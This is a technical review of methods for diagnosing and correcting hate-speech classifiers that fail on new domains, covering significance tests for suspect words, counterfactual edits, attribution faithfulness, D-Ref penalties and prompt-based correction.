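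### Testing for chance

Suppose the source model mislabels 20% of the harmless target posts that don't contain "females". If the word made no difference, each of the 12 posts with it would also have a 20% chance of being a false positive. The probability of eight or more is then

Σ C(12, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 8 to 12, which is about 0.0006

This is a one-sided binomial test, because it only checks for an unusually high error rate. It treats the 20% as exact, although that figure is also an estimate. If the 20% comes from 60 false positives among 300 posts, Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.0008.

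Both tests assume that the posts are independent. If the 12 posts are six texts that each appear twice, the evidence is only four false positives out of six, and the binomial probability rises to 0.017. Retweets and repeated posts by one author should therefore count once, or at least not as independent evidence.

An analyst who has examined many words needs a stricter standard. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies the probability by the number of candidates, which gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one harmless candidate would look this suspicious. With 50 candidates, the result for "females" is 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 500, it is 0.29, and the same eight errors are no longer convincing.

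The label check can change this result. Suppose annotators reread the eight false positives and decide that two are hateful. That leaves six false positives in ten harmless posts, and the corrected probability for 50 candidates is 0.32, so the analyst would drop the word. But suppose they also reread the posts with "females" that both the labels and the model called hateful, and find three harmless ones. The count becomes nine out of 13, and the corrected probability falls to 0.008. (This assumes that the 20% rate elsewhere stays the same.)

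#### Narrowing the candidates first

A correction for multiple tests must count every word that the target errors could have put on the list. If D-Ref uses the target errors to cut its 500 hate tokens to 20, correcting for only 20 would be too lenient. Shortening the list with source data alone avoids this problem, so an analyst who chooses 50 words from source labels and source attribution scores needs to correct only for those 50.

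Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple test for this stage. For a word that occurs n times, they compare the share p̂ of its occurrences that have a given label with the share p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In the Waseem corpus as Bose and colleagues downloaded it, p₀ is 0.268 for hate. If half the tweets containing a word are hateful, z is 7.4 when the word occurs in 200 tweets but only 1.7 when it occurs in ten. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They used a 1% significance level and corrected for all 28,000 words in its vocabulary, which requires a z of about 5.

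"Competency Problems" argues that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label, so every such correlation is spurious. By that standard, even a slur that nearly always indicates hate would be suspect. A diagnostician only needs to know whether the word's relation to the label changes between domains. The paper's z-test is still useful for finding what the model could have learned from the source. However, a high z doesn't mean a large effect, since very common words pass with small deviations. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z values for one of the three labels.

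Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, calculated how many uninformative words look predictive by luck. Take V words that are equally common in both classes, each with a probability of at most p, and D examples split evenly between the classes. A word looks predictive if the logarithm of its observed frequency in one class divided by that in the other exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of such words is at least

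V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D) × (1/p − 1)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose 1,000 uninformative words each occur in 1% of posts, and set γ to ln 2, so that a word counts only if it appears more than twice as often in hateful posts as in harmless ones. For 1,000 posts, the formula gives at least 14 such words. The true number should be much higher, because the proof uses only a quarter of the variance to get a simple lower limit. With the full variance, the expected number is about 135.

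With 20,000 posts, by the same calculation, far fewer than one word would look predictive by chance. A source corpus of that size can therefore remove most of the accidental candidates that a diagnostic set would produce. But if the words are rare, each occurring in only 0.1% of the posts, about 60 of the 1,000 will still look predictive by chance.

An analyst can also drop words that are too rare to reach significance. With a 20% error rate elsewhere and 50 candidates, a word that appears in only four harmless target posts can't reach significance even if all four are false positives, since 0.2⁴ × 50 is 0.08. Five out of five would be enough. Dropping words with fewer than five harmless target posts loses nothing and reduces the number of candidates. The analyst can make this choice from word counts alone, without using the model's errors.

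#### Confirming on new posts

The surviving candidates then need testing on new posts. Suppose five words survive, and annotators find 40 new harmless posts with "females", of which the model mislabels 16. The binomial probability of at least that many errors by chance is about 0.003, or 0.015 after correction for five words. The new error rate is 40%, compared with 67% in the original 12 posts. Some decrease is normal because words with error counts that were high by chance were more likely to become candidates, so the new rate is the better estimate of the harm.

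### Editing the suspected cause

Even when a model is confirmed to make more errors on posts containing a suspect word, the cause may be something else in those posts, such as sarcasm or swearing. A direct test is to change only that word and run the model again.

Suppose the model mislabels 20 of 50 harmless posts that contain "females", and replacing the word with "students" corrects 14 of the 20. The word may still not be the cause, because predictions close to the decision threshold may change after almost any edit. To check for this, a control edit replaces another noun in the same post, such as "match" with "game". The table compares the two edits on the 20 false positives, with invented counts.

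| Which edit corrects the prediction | Posts |
|---|---|
| Only replacing "females" | 11 |
| Only the control edit | 1 |
| Both edits | 3 |
| Neither edit | 5 |

Only the 12 posts in the first two rows distinguish the edits. If both edits were equally effective, each of these posts would be equally likely to fall in either row, and the chance of 11 or more in the first row would be 0.003. The model therefore seems to react to the word "females" in particular.

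The other 30 posts need the same edits, because editing only the existing false positives can't show whether an edit creates new ones. Suppose replacing "females" turns one of the 30 into a new false positive and the control edit turns two. The number of false positives then falls from 20 to 7 with the first edit and from 20 to 18 with the control. The difference of 11 is a better measure of the word's effect than the 14 corrections alone.

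A test set should also include edits that change the correct label, because a classifier that called every post harmless would make no mistakes on edits that keep posts harmless. For example, changing "Females deserve equal pay" to "Females deserve a beating" tests whether the model can still recognise an attack.

Gardner and colleagues similarly advise that edits to a dataset should change the label about half the time. In the edited yes-or-no questions they examined, the label had changed 43% of the time for a typical word, and most of the original correlations between single words and answers had disappeared. In edited film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

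#### Unnatural and hand-picked edits

Removing "women" from "Women deserve equal pay everywhere" leaves the sentence without a subject, so if the prediction changes, the model may have reacted to the broken grammar. Replacing a word can also change the meaning. For example, replacing "females" with "people" in a hateful post may remove the attack on a group, so a changed prediction could be correct. Someone should therefore relabel the edited posts without seeing the model's predictions.

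In their own experiment, Gardner and colleagues gave models single words with no context, because automatic replacement would have made most inputs nonsensical. In SNLI, the words most strongly associated with a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. A model may treat a word differently in a full sentence, as they acknowledge, so this result is weaker evidence than a successful edit of a real post.

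One way to screen edits is to limit how much they change a text. Kuleshov and colleagues required edited texts to be similar to the original in meaning, measured with word embeddings, and in probability under a language model. The second condition helps exclude ungrammatical edits. People classified the resulting texts about as accurately as the originals and rated their writing quality similarly.

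Experiments by Kuleshov and colleagues also show why an analyst should not try many replacements and report the one that works. One of their classifiers was 94.7% accurate on Yelp reviews and 94.5% accurate after random changes to the text. When an algorithm searched for the replacements that would mislead it most, accuracy fell to 33.2%, although edits typically replaced only about 10% of the words. One explanation they suggest is that synonyms can have different accidental associations. For example, "definitely" but not "certainly" may happen to be more common in positive reviews.

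If replacing "females" changes a prediction, the replacement word might be the cause. To guard against this, an analyst can choose several replacements before running the model and average the results. The control words also need several replacements, chosen in the same way.

Editing one word can fail to reveal a real cause when several words have the same effect, as in the integrated-gradients example with "women" and "sports". The analyst shouldn't rule out a word until they have also tried changing it together with other suspected words.

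The same approach works for error slices, though the edits take longer. If a model seems to misclassify posts that quote an insult, someone can rewrite the quotation as a description ("he insulted her") and, as a control, rewrite a similar amount of text elsewhere. If both edits correct the errors equally often, the quotation may not be the cause.

### Comparing nearly identical texts

Editing a post shows how a model uses a word, but someone must still decide, for each edited post, whether the word ought to affect the label. Wang and Culotta compare existing sentences that have similar contexts, so they don't have to write new posts. For each sentence containing the word, they take up to five words on either side of it and find the most similar context from a sentence without the word. They measure similarity with BERT's internal representations.

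They then calculate an average effect from the sentences' true labels, which are 1 or −1:

τ = (1/N) × Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match)

In film reviews, for example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2 to the effect of "refreshing". A sentence about the direction of "spielberg" and its match about the direction of "kevin" are both positive, so that pair contributes 0 to the effect of "spielberg". If a word has five pairs that contribute 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, τ is their average, 0.8.

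A high average suggests that the word matters to the label, provided the contexts are alike. Poor matches make τ unreliable, so Wang and Culotta combine it with measures of match quality and the word's weight in an initial text classifier. They train a second classifier on words that people have marked as spurious or genuine. A word is genuine here if it would help to determine the label with everything else held constant, which is not quite the same as being stable between domains.

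The table gives the *AUC* of this word classifier, the probability that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine word. Guessing would score 0.5. In the last column, the classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Trained on words from the same dataset | Trained on words from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
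| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

(The paper's text describes the toxic tweets as the exception that got worse after transfer, but these figures show a gain for the tweets and a loss for the comments.)

These scores are good enough to help rank candidates but too low to settle whether a particular word is spurious. For example, the classifier labelled "parasites" spurious in the toxic comments, although the annotators had marked it genuine. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the mistakes to small samples, because some genuine words were too rare to have good matches. Their datasets had 6,774 to 20,232 texts, so close matches would be much harder to find in a diagnostic set of a few hundred posts.

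With enough labelled posts, an analyst could calculate τ separately for the source and target. A large effect in one and none in the other would suggest that the word's relation to the label differs even in similar contexts. Calculating τ with the model's predictions in place of the true labels would show how the model's output differs between matched posts. Either comparison could be misleading if the matched posts differ outside the ten surrounding words.

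### Checking the attribution method

Edits can rule out words that an attribution method wrongly suggested, but they can't test words the method never listed. So it is important to know whether the method's scores are *faithful*, meaning they reflect what the model actually used.

#### Faithfulness in a new domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested five attribution methods, including all three that D-Ref can use. They trained BERT on reviews from one source and applied it to reviews from others. They measured comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are masked, and sufficiency, which is how well the prediction is preserved when the model receives only those tokens. They averaged each measure over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and scaled it using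 the model's output for a blank input.

They expected both measures to fall in new domains, but the scores often rose. The scores for randomly chosen tokens often rose too, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The table gives comprehensiveness for some of the models. SST and IMDB are both collections of film reviews.

| Training data | Test data | Random tokens | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
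|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon instruments | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon pantry | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On pantry products, integrated gradients were barely better than random selection, and DeepLIFT was worse. Scaled attention was clearly better than random in every case. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method in a new domain only if it beats a random baseline there.

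This casts some doubt on the word lists that Bose and colleagues published, which came from integrated gradients, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the experiments used reviews, not hate speech. Masking also produces unnatural text, which may cause some of the fall in probability. The random baseline partly accounts for this because it masks the same number of tokens.

#### Planted shortcuts

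Another way to test attribution is to deliberately teach a model a false cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to a copy of part of the training data and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another added token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

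To check that the models had learned the cues, the researchers built test texts whose labels depended only on the cue tokens. Models trained with the cues were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered most and could count how many of them an attribution method ranked at the top. The table gives the results on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. LSTM is an older type of neural network for language, and LIME is a method that hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

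| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from zeros | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 changed texts | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, size of gradient | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME with 3,000 changed texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

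On BERT, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline missed the single planted token in more than half the texts. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline and the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities raised the result from 0.41 to 0.69. Gradient size worked much better, but it doesn't show which class a token favours. On the LSTM, integrated gradients worked better than gradient size, so a method's success on one model is poor evidence that it will work on another.

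LIME's results depended on how it hid words. Replacing them with the token for unknown words usually worked better than using BERT's mask token, and deleting them was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token worked less well because it did not appear when the model was trained on the task. The same problem could affect any test that masks or removes a suspected word.

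Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. The study didn't test scaled attention or DeepLIFT. The planted tokens were perfect predictors that never occurred in ordinary text, so they were probably easier to find than a word such as "females", which has normal uses and predicts hate only some of the time.

#### Unknown causes and false alarms

Someone who knows which token to look for can easily check its rank, but diagnosis is harder because the cause is unknown. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in data and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, methods that look for human concepts inside a model, and rankings of influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially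 when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution could suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not. A suspicious word at the top of a list could therefore be a false alarm, and finding no suspicious words wouldn't rule out reliance on a spurious cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a common measure for comparing explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

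The two positions are compatible if attribution's success depends on the model, the method and the kind of cue, as the results of Bastings and colleagues suggest. All of these tests date from 2021 and 2022, and those on text used BERT and LSTM models, so they can't show how well attribution works on much larger language models.

A platform can run a small version of the planted test on its own classifier. It adds a made-up word to some source posts, labels those posts as hate and trains a copy of the model on them. It then inserts the word into harmless target posts and runs the attribution method on both models. The method should rank the word near the top for the copy, at least where the word changes the prediction, but not for the original model, which never learned the cue. For a classifier like the one Bose and colleagues trained on Waseem, training the copy would take about 12 minutes.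 If the method fails this easy test, there is little reason to trust its word lists.

### What each result permits

The table lists the conclusions an analyst can draw about a suspected word. "Source error rate" means how often the classifier makes the same kind of error on held-out source posts that contain the word.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model's answers are right under the source rule but wrong under the target rule. | The change of rule can explain the errors, which are weak evidence against the word. |
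| The excess of errors disappears after annotators reread both errors and correct predictions. | Wrong labels explain the excess. |
| The word fails the corrected chance test. | The evidence is insufficient. The word may still be a cause, especially if it is rare. |
| The word passes, but only on the posts that first made it suspicious. | The word deserves testing on new posts. |
| The word passes on new posts, but editing it changes no more predictions than control edits do. | The model does badly on posts with the word, but something else in them may be responsible. |
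| The word has a high attribution score, but editing it has no effect. | The score may be a false alarm, or other words may be enough to produce the same prediction. |
| Editing the word has a clear effect despite a low attribution score. | The model uses the word, and the attribution method missed it. |
| Editing the word corrects errors, but the source error rate is just as high. | The word contributes to the errors, but there is no sign that the new domain made it more misleading. |
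| Editing the word corrects errors, the target error rate is higher, and the word's relation to the label differs between domains. | The model relies on an unstable feature, and this causes some of its target errors. |

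## Correcting the model, and what the diagnosis adds

After each epoch, D-Ref acts on its whole list of suspected words without testing them individually. Bose and colleagues judged the result by the corrected model's macro-F1 on target test data, so their experiments measure the effect of acting on the whole list, including any words that caused no errors.

### Masking, penalties and group names

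The simplest of D-Ref's three corrections is masking, which hides the listed tokens in the source posts during the next epoch. If "females" is on the list, a blank replaces it, so the model can't strengthen the link between the word and hate. But masking also hides information that may be needed to understand the rest of the post.

The second correction leaves the text alone and changes the loss that training minimises:

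L = L′ + λ × Σ φ(t)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, φ(t) is the attribution score of a listed token t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, L′ is 0.30, and the scores are 0.6 for "females" and 0.2 for "feminist". The penalty is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the total loss is 0.70. A version of the model that gives both words a score of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.08. Training would push the model towards that version even if its classification loss rose to 0.50, since the total would be 0.58. Squaring the scores makes the penalty act mainly on high ones. Reducing a score from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by 0.11, while reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.03.

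Bose and colleagues compute both parts of the loss on source posts, so the model never trains on the target posts. The target labels affect only the list of tokens and the choice of settings.

The third correction adds the 67 fixed group names to D-Ref's list and applies the same penalty to all of them.

A penalty can also affect words that aren't on the list. In one hateful post from Dynamic, a model trained on Waseem treated "blacks" as a sign of non-hate. D-Ref listed "africans" and "dark" but not "blacks", yet the corrected model relied less on "blacks" too. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the words' similar meanings. This effect partly makes up for gaps in the list, but penalising a wrongly suspected word could also weaken useful words with similar meanings.

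### Results on six pairs of corpora

Each of the three corpora served as the source for the other two, which makes six source-target pairs. Bose and colleagues trained every version five times on each pair. Without correction, BERT had an average macro-F1 of 57.3. The table gives the averages with correction for each attribution method.

| Correction | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
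|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the fixed group names | 58.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Masking D-Ref's tokens | 57.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Penalty on D-Ref's tokens | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Penalty on both lists | 59.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

All 12 averages are above 57.3, but the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. With the penalty on D-Ref's tokens, the standard deviation over five runs ranged from 0.7 to 5.5 points across pairs and attribution methods. Averaging over six pairs removes much of this noise. If the runs were independent, the largest gain from this penalty (1.6 points, with integrated gradients) would have a standard error of about 0.7. This gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

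Bose and colleagues also tested each pair for a significant improvement over the uncorrected model. Penalising D-Ref's tokens gave one in four of the six pairs with scaled attention and in three with each of the other two methods. Penalising the fixed list's tokens gave one in three pairs with scaled attention, and in one and none with the other two. They did not test whether the difference between D-Ref and the fixed list was significant.

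Even the corrected models do poorly on a new corpus. With integrated gradients, the penalty raised the HatEval-trained model's score on Dynamic by 3.2 points to 56.4, the largest gain among the six source-target pairs. BERT trained on Dynamic itself scores 85.1, so the correction closed about a tenth of the gap. Models trained on Waseem remained close to chance on the other two corpora.

Which words are penalised may matter less than how the penalty works. Bose and colleagues also ran BERT with two versions of Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on group names, which uses a different attribution method. These averaged 54.3 and 56.0, both below the uncorrected model. The fixed list, which includes many of the same names, averaged 58.8 with scaled attention.

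### The cost in source performance and computing time

Correction lowered the models' average macro-F1 on their own source data from 71.3 to between 68.2 and 69.4, depending on the attribution method. Bose and colleagues expected a fall because they were fitting the models to the target. Most of the fall came from HatEval, where the score was already low. With integrated gradients, the average fell by 4.2 points on HatEval but by less than one point on each of the other two corpora.

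The penalty may not have caused the whole fall in performance on source data, because Bose and colleagues selected the uncorrected model using source validation data and the corrected models using target validation data. A fair comparison would select all the models using target validation data and then score them on source data.

Integrated gradients are slow to compute on a large corpus. One ordinary epoch on Dynamic took about 4 minutes, compared with 7 using scaled attention, 19 using DeepLIFT and 59 using integrated gradients. Six epochs with integrated gradients take almost six hours, so running all 28 combinations of settings would take about a week. The 36 combinations for scaled attention would take about a day. Since the two methods gave nearly equal scores, scaled attention seems the better choice for correction.

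### What the labels bought

Every model in the comparison, including the uncorrected one, used the target labels to choose settings. The 57.3 therefore already includes some benefit from the labels, but the experiments don't show how much. D-Ref also used the labels to build its list, and a comparison with the fixed list, which people wrote without seeing the target data, shows what it gained. D-Ref's list scored 0.1 points lower with scaled attention, 1.3 higher with integrated gradients and 0.8 higher with DeepLIFT. When each list is paired with its best attribution method, D-Ref's scored 0.1 points higher.

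The follow-up paper's list contains influential tokens that a domain classifier associates with the source, so it doesn't depend on the model's errors on target posts. The method first continues BERT's general training on unlabelled target posts, hiding words and training the model to guess them. It then trains the model on labelled source posts, with a penalty on the listed tokens.

Bose and colleagues had also tested D-Ref with the same extra training on target text. The model with this training but no penalty averaged 58.1 in both papers, and its score on each of the six pairs was the same in both. The table gives the averages with a penalty.

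| Penalised tokens | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed group names | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Found with the domain classifier | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Found by D-Ref from target errors | 59.6 | 60.8 |

D-Ref also averaged 59.8 with integrated gradients, which the follow-up didn't use. With the same attribution method, building the list from target errors gains only 0.3 or 0.4 points over building it with the domain classifier. With DeepLIFT, the gain comes from a single pair, Waseem to Dynamic, where D-Ref scored 51.5 and the domain-classifier method 48.8, and both results varied by almost five points between training runs. On the other five pairs, the domain-classifier method scored an average of 0.2 points higher.

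In their follow-up, Bose and colleagues say they left D-Ref out because it extracts its terms from labelled target posts, which would make the comparison unfair. But they tuned and selected every model in that paper, including their own, on labelled target sets of the same size as D-Ref's. Both methods therefore needed the same amount of labelling, so the comparison would have been fairer than they imply.

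Very different lists thus led to similar scores. D-Ref's lists contain "feminist" and "females", while the others contain "furniture", "november" and many word fragments. The scores may be similar because penalising almost any set of influential source words makes a model use more of the context. Penalising randomly chosen influential tokens would test this explanation, but neither paper reports such a control.

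Even if D-Ref's list improves the score only a little, it may still help someone who wants to know why the model fails, since a list based on the model's errors is more likely to explain them.

### Training on the target labels instead

The most obvious use for 1,000 labelled target posts is to train on them, which Bose and colleagues did not test. A platform could use 800 of the posts to continue training the source model and the other 200 to choose settings. At the speed they report for Waseem, an epoch on 800 posts would take about 11 seconds. D-Ref would be worth its extra complexity only if it did better than this training or improved a model that had already been trained on the labels.

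The closest evidence comes from research on other languages. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained a multilingual model on 20,000 English examples and then on 10 to 2,000 examples in a target language, drawing ten random samples of each size. The table gives the average macro-F1, converted to a 0–100 scale, for models whose English examples came from Dynamic. The last two columns give scores on translated versions of HateCheck, which were not used in training.

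| Target language | Same dataset, 20 labels | Same dataset, 200 labels | Same dataset, 2,000 labels | HateCheck, 20 labels | HateCheck, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66 | 75 | 82 | 83 | 80 |
| Portuguese | 63 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Italian | 63 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 75 |
| Arabic | 52 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 31 |
| Hindi | 52 | 56 | 60 | 57 | 33 |

The Spanish row is the most similar to the experiments with D-Ref, because its target tweets come from the Spanish part of HatEval. There the scores roughly follow

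macro-F1 = 55.4 + 3.63 × ln N

where N is the number of target labels. Each doubling of N therefore adds about 2.5 points, and 1,000 labels give a score of about 80. D-Ref's penalty gained 1.1 to 1.6 points on average without the extra training on target text, less than one doubling of the Spanish labels.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of direct training for a platform that works only in English. A model trained on English examples knows little about how people insult each other in Spanish, so it gains a lot from the first few Spanish labels. Röttger and colleagues also divided the Spanish tweets at random, while Bose and colleagues used HatEval's official English splits, which differ from each other. Finally, the label counts leave out a separate development set of 500 examples (300 for Arabic), so the 200-label models needed up to 700 labels in total.

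The HateCheck columns show a danger in training on a narrow target sample. With more Arabic or Hindi labels, the models improved on the dataset that supplied the labels but lost about half their score on HateCheck. They moved towards labelling everything non-hateful, and a model that did so would score 23. Röttger and colleagues note that the Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about hate between Islamic sects. The models may have learned new unstable features from these topics. They may also have been affected by how few of the tweets were hateful, only 12% in Hindi and 23% in Arabic.

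A platform can also combine its labels with selected source data. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, collected about 266,000 labelled examples from 14 datasets. For each labelled target example, their method finds the examples in other languages with the most similar embeddings. It then trains a new classifier on both the target and the retrieved examples. The table shows results averaged over their eight target languages. The last column shows their version of Röttger and colleagues' approach, using whichever of three English datasets gave the best result.

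| Target labels | Target labels alone | With 2,000 retrieved examples | English training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| 500 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.2 |

Retrieved examples improved performance greatly with 20 target labels but by only 1.3 to 1.6 points with 200 or more. With 200 labels, a classifier with no other hate-speech training came within 1.5 points of one with 2,000 extra examples. These models also needed a separate validation set of 500 labelled examples. Still, a platform with about 1,000 labels should probably train a classifier on them as a baseline before trying to repair an old one.

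### Retraining the last layer

A large model trained on a few hundred posts can memorise them. Last-layer retraining reduces this risk by adjusting only the final layer. In the version of BERT that Bose and colleagues used, that layer turns 768 numbers into two class scores and has 1,538 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 110 million in the whole model.

The method normally uses a balanced set, and a diagnosis can identify what to balance. If "women" is the suspected word, the analyst sorts the labelled posts into four groups by whether they are hateful and whether they contain the word. The new last layer trains on the same number of posts from each group. In this set the word no longer predicts the label, so the layer must use other information from the frozen layers.

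The smallest group limits how many posts can be used for retraining. Suppose a diagnostic set of 1,000 posts includes 30 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones that contain "women". Taking 20 from each of the four groups gives only 80 training posts, so the platform would need to label more posts that contain the word. Retraining the last layer also can't help if the frozen layers don't represent a distinction the classifier needs, such as whether a post makes an attack or quotes one.

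### Correcting a model through its prompt

A company that rents access to a language model usually can't change its parameters, but it can change the instructions sent with each post. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, present a method that turns a few explained mistakes into such instructions:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and collect its wrong answers.
2. Cluster these errors by the model's internal representation of each question and answer. Choose the error nearest the centre of each cluster.
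3. Have a person explain each chosen error. Give the model the question, its wrong answer and the explanation, and revise the explanation until the model answers correctly. If several attempts fail, use another error from the cluster.
4. Have a second language model write 50 candidate summaries of the explanations.
5. Select one summary and add it to the prompt for every new question.

To score summary s in the last step, FLEx calculates

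J(s) = Σ wᵢ × cos(Δ_explanation,ᵢ, Δ_summary,ᵢ)

Each Δ is the change in the model's internal representation of error i when the explanation or the summary is added after the question and the wrong answer. The cosine is high when the explanation and the summary change the representation in similar directions. The weight wᵢ is the share of all errors in error i's cluster, so common kinds of error count for more.

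Avsian and colleagues tested FLEx on 11 open models and three benchmarks, using 4 to 11 explanations for each model and benchmark. Compared with asking the model to reason step by step, FLEx raised average accuracy by 8.7 points on counterfactual questions, 1.5 on school mathematics and 11.8 on following instructions about how to reason. The added text averaged 162 tokens. In mathematics, sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy more, by 3.6 points.

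The quality of the explanations mattered. Verified human explanations raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points over the three benchmarks. (The paper gives 8.95, but its three benchmark gains average 7.4.) Unchecked explanations written by a language model lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and correct solutions without explanations of the errors lowered it by 0.7 points. The human and model-written explanations differed both in who wrote them and in whether they were checked, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

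For hate speech, an explanation might state that a post quoting an insult to condemn it isn't hateful. A diagnostic set should contain enough errors for a handful of such explanations. But the check in step 3 would be weak because there are only two labels, so once "hateful" is known to be wrong, the model can get the right answer by switching to the other label. FLEx still helped on the counterfactual questions, which also had yes-or-no answers, so a weak check may be enough if people write good explanations. A platform should still test the final prompt on new posts of both classes, since an instruction about quotations may cause the model to miss attacks written as quotations.

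Steps 2 and 5 require the model's internal representations, which closed models usually don't provide. Preparing the summary with an open model might solve this. Avsian and colleagues took summaries made from the errors of ten other models and gave them to a single model, Qwen-7B. Nine of the ten summaries raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on the counterfactual questions by 0.9 to 6.7 points, compared with 8.1 for its own summary. They didn't test closed models or hate speech, and in the main experiments the explained errors came from the same kind of data as the test questions. It remains an open question whether a few explanations can correct errors caused by a change of domain.

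### When an unstable feature is worth keeping

All the penalties above push a suspected word's influence towards zero, even if the word still carries some information in the target domain. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) study when a model should keep such a feature. They cite evidence that models restricted to stable features often predict no better in new domains than models that use every feature. They explain that some causes of the outcome are usually missing from the data, and an unstable feature can stand in for them. In moderation, an author's contempt for women can't be observed directly, but their use of the word "females" may be a sign of it.

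Their main example has an outcome Y, an observed cause C₂, an unobserved cause C₁ and an unstable feature X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model given only C₂ predicts Y as C₂. A model also given X predicts Y as 1.5 × C₂ + 0.5 × X, because X carries information about C₁. The table gives the mean squared error of both models in three target domains, calculated from these equations.

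| Change in the target | Model with C₂ and X | Model with C₂ only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra variation of variance 4 in C₁ | 2.5 | 6.0 |

Extra noise in X makes it less informative about C₁, but the model does better without X only when the variance of that noise exceeds 2, so a small disturbance isn't a reason to drop X. When C₁ itself varies more, X becomes more valuable, because a model without X can't account for any of the extra variation.

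Zuo and Wang's method, EACS, tries to recognise these situations from unlabelled target data. It pools data from several labelled domains and trains one model on each combination of features. It then learns which combination works best given a domain's statistics, such as the variances of the features and the correlations between them. For a new domain, it calculates the same statistics and uses them to pick or average the models.

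The gains on real data were modest. One test was to predict bicycle rentals from the weather, with each day as a separate domain. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all the weather variables. A method that keeps only features with a stable relation to the outcome kept none, and its error was 47.44. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day did best, at 30.37. In a second test, on incomes in different US states, EACS was only slightly better than ordinary regression (0.6140 against 0.6165).

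EACS needs several labelled training domains, including some in which the unstable feature becomes unreliable, and a platform with one source corpus doesn't have these. A second limit would remain even with more domains. In the last two rows of the table, C₂ and X have exactly the same joint distribution, yet the model should drop X in one case and keep it in the other. Zuo and Wang point out that no rule based only on unlabelled target data can choose correctly in both.

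Target labels make it possible to distinguish the two cases by measuring both models' errors. This is a stronger argument for a diagnostic set than the small advantage of D-Ref's lists. The same labelled posts can also show whether a suspected word still helps predict hate in the target domain.

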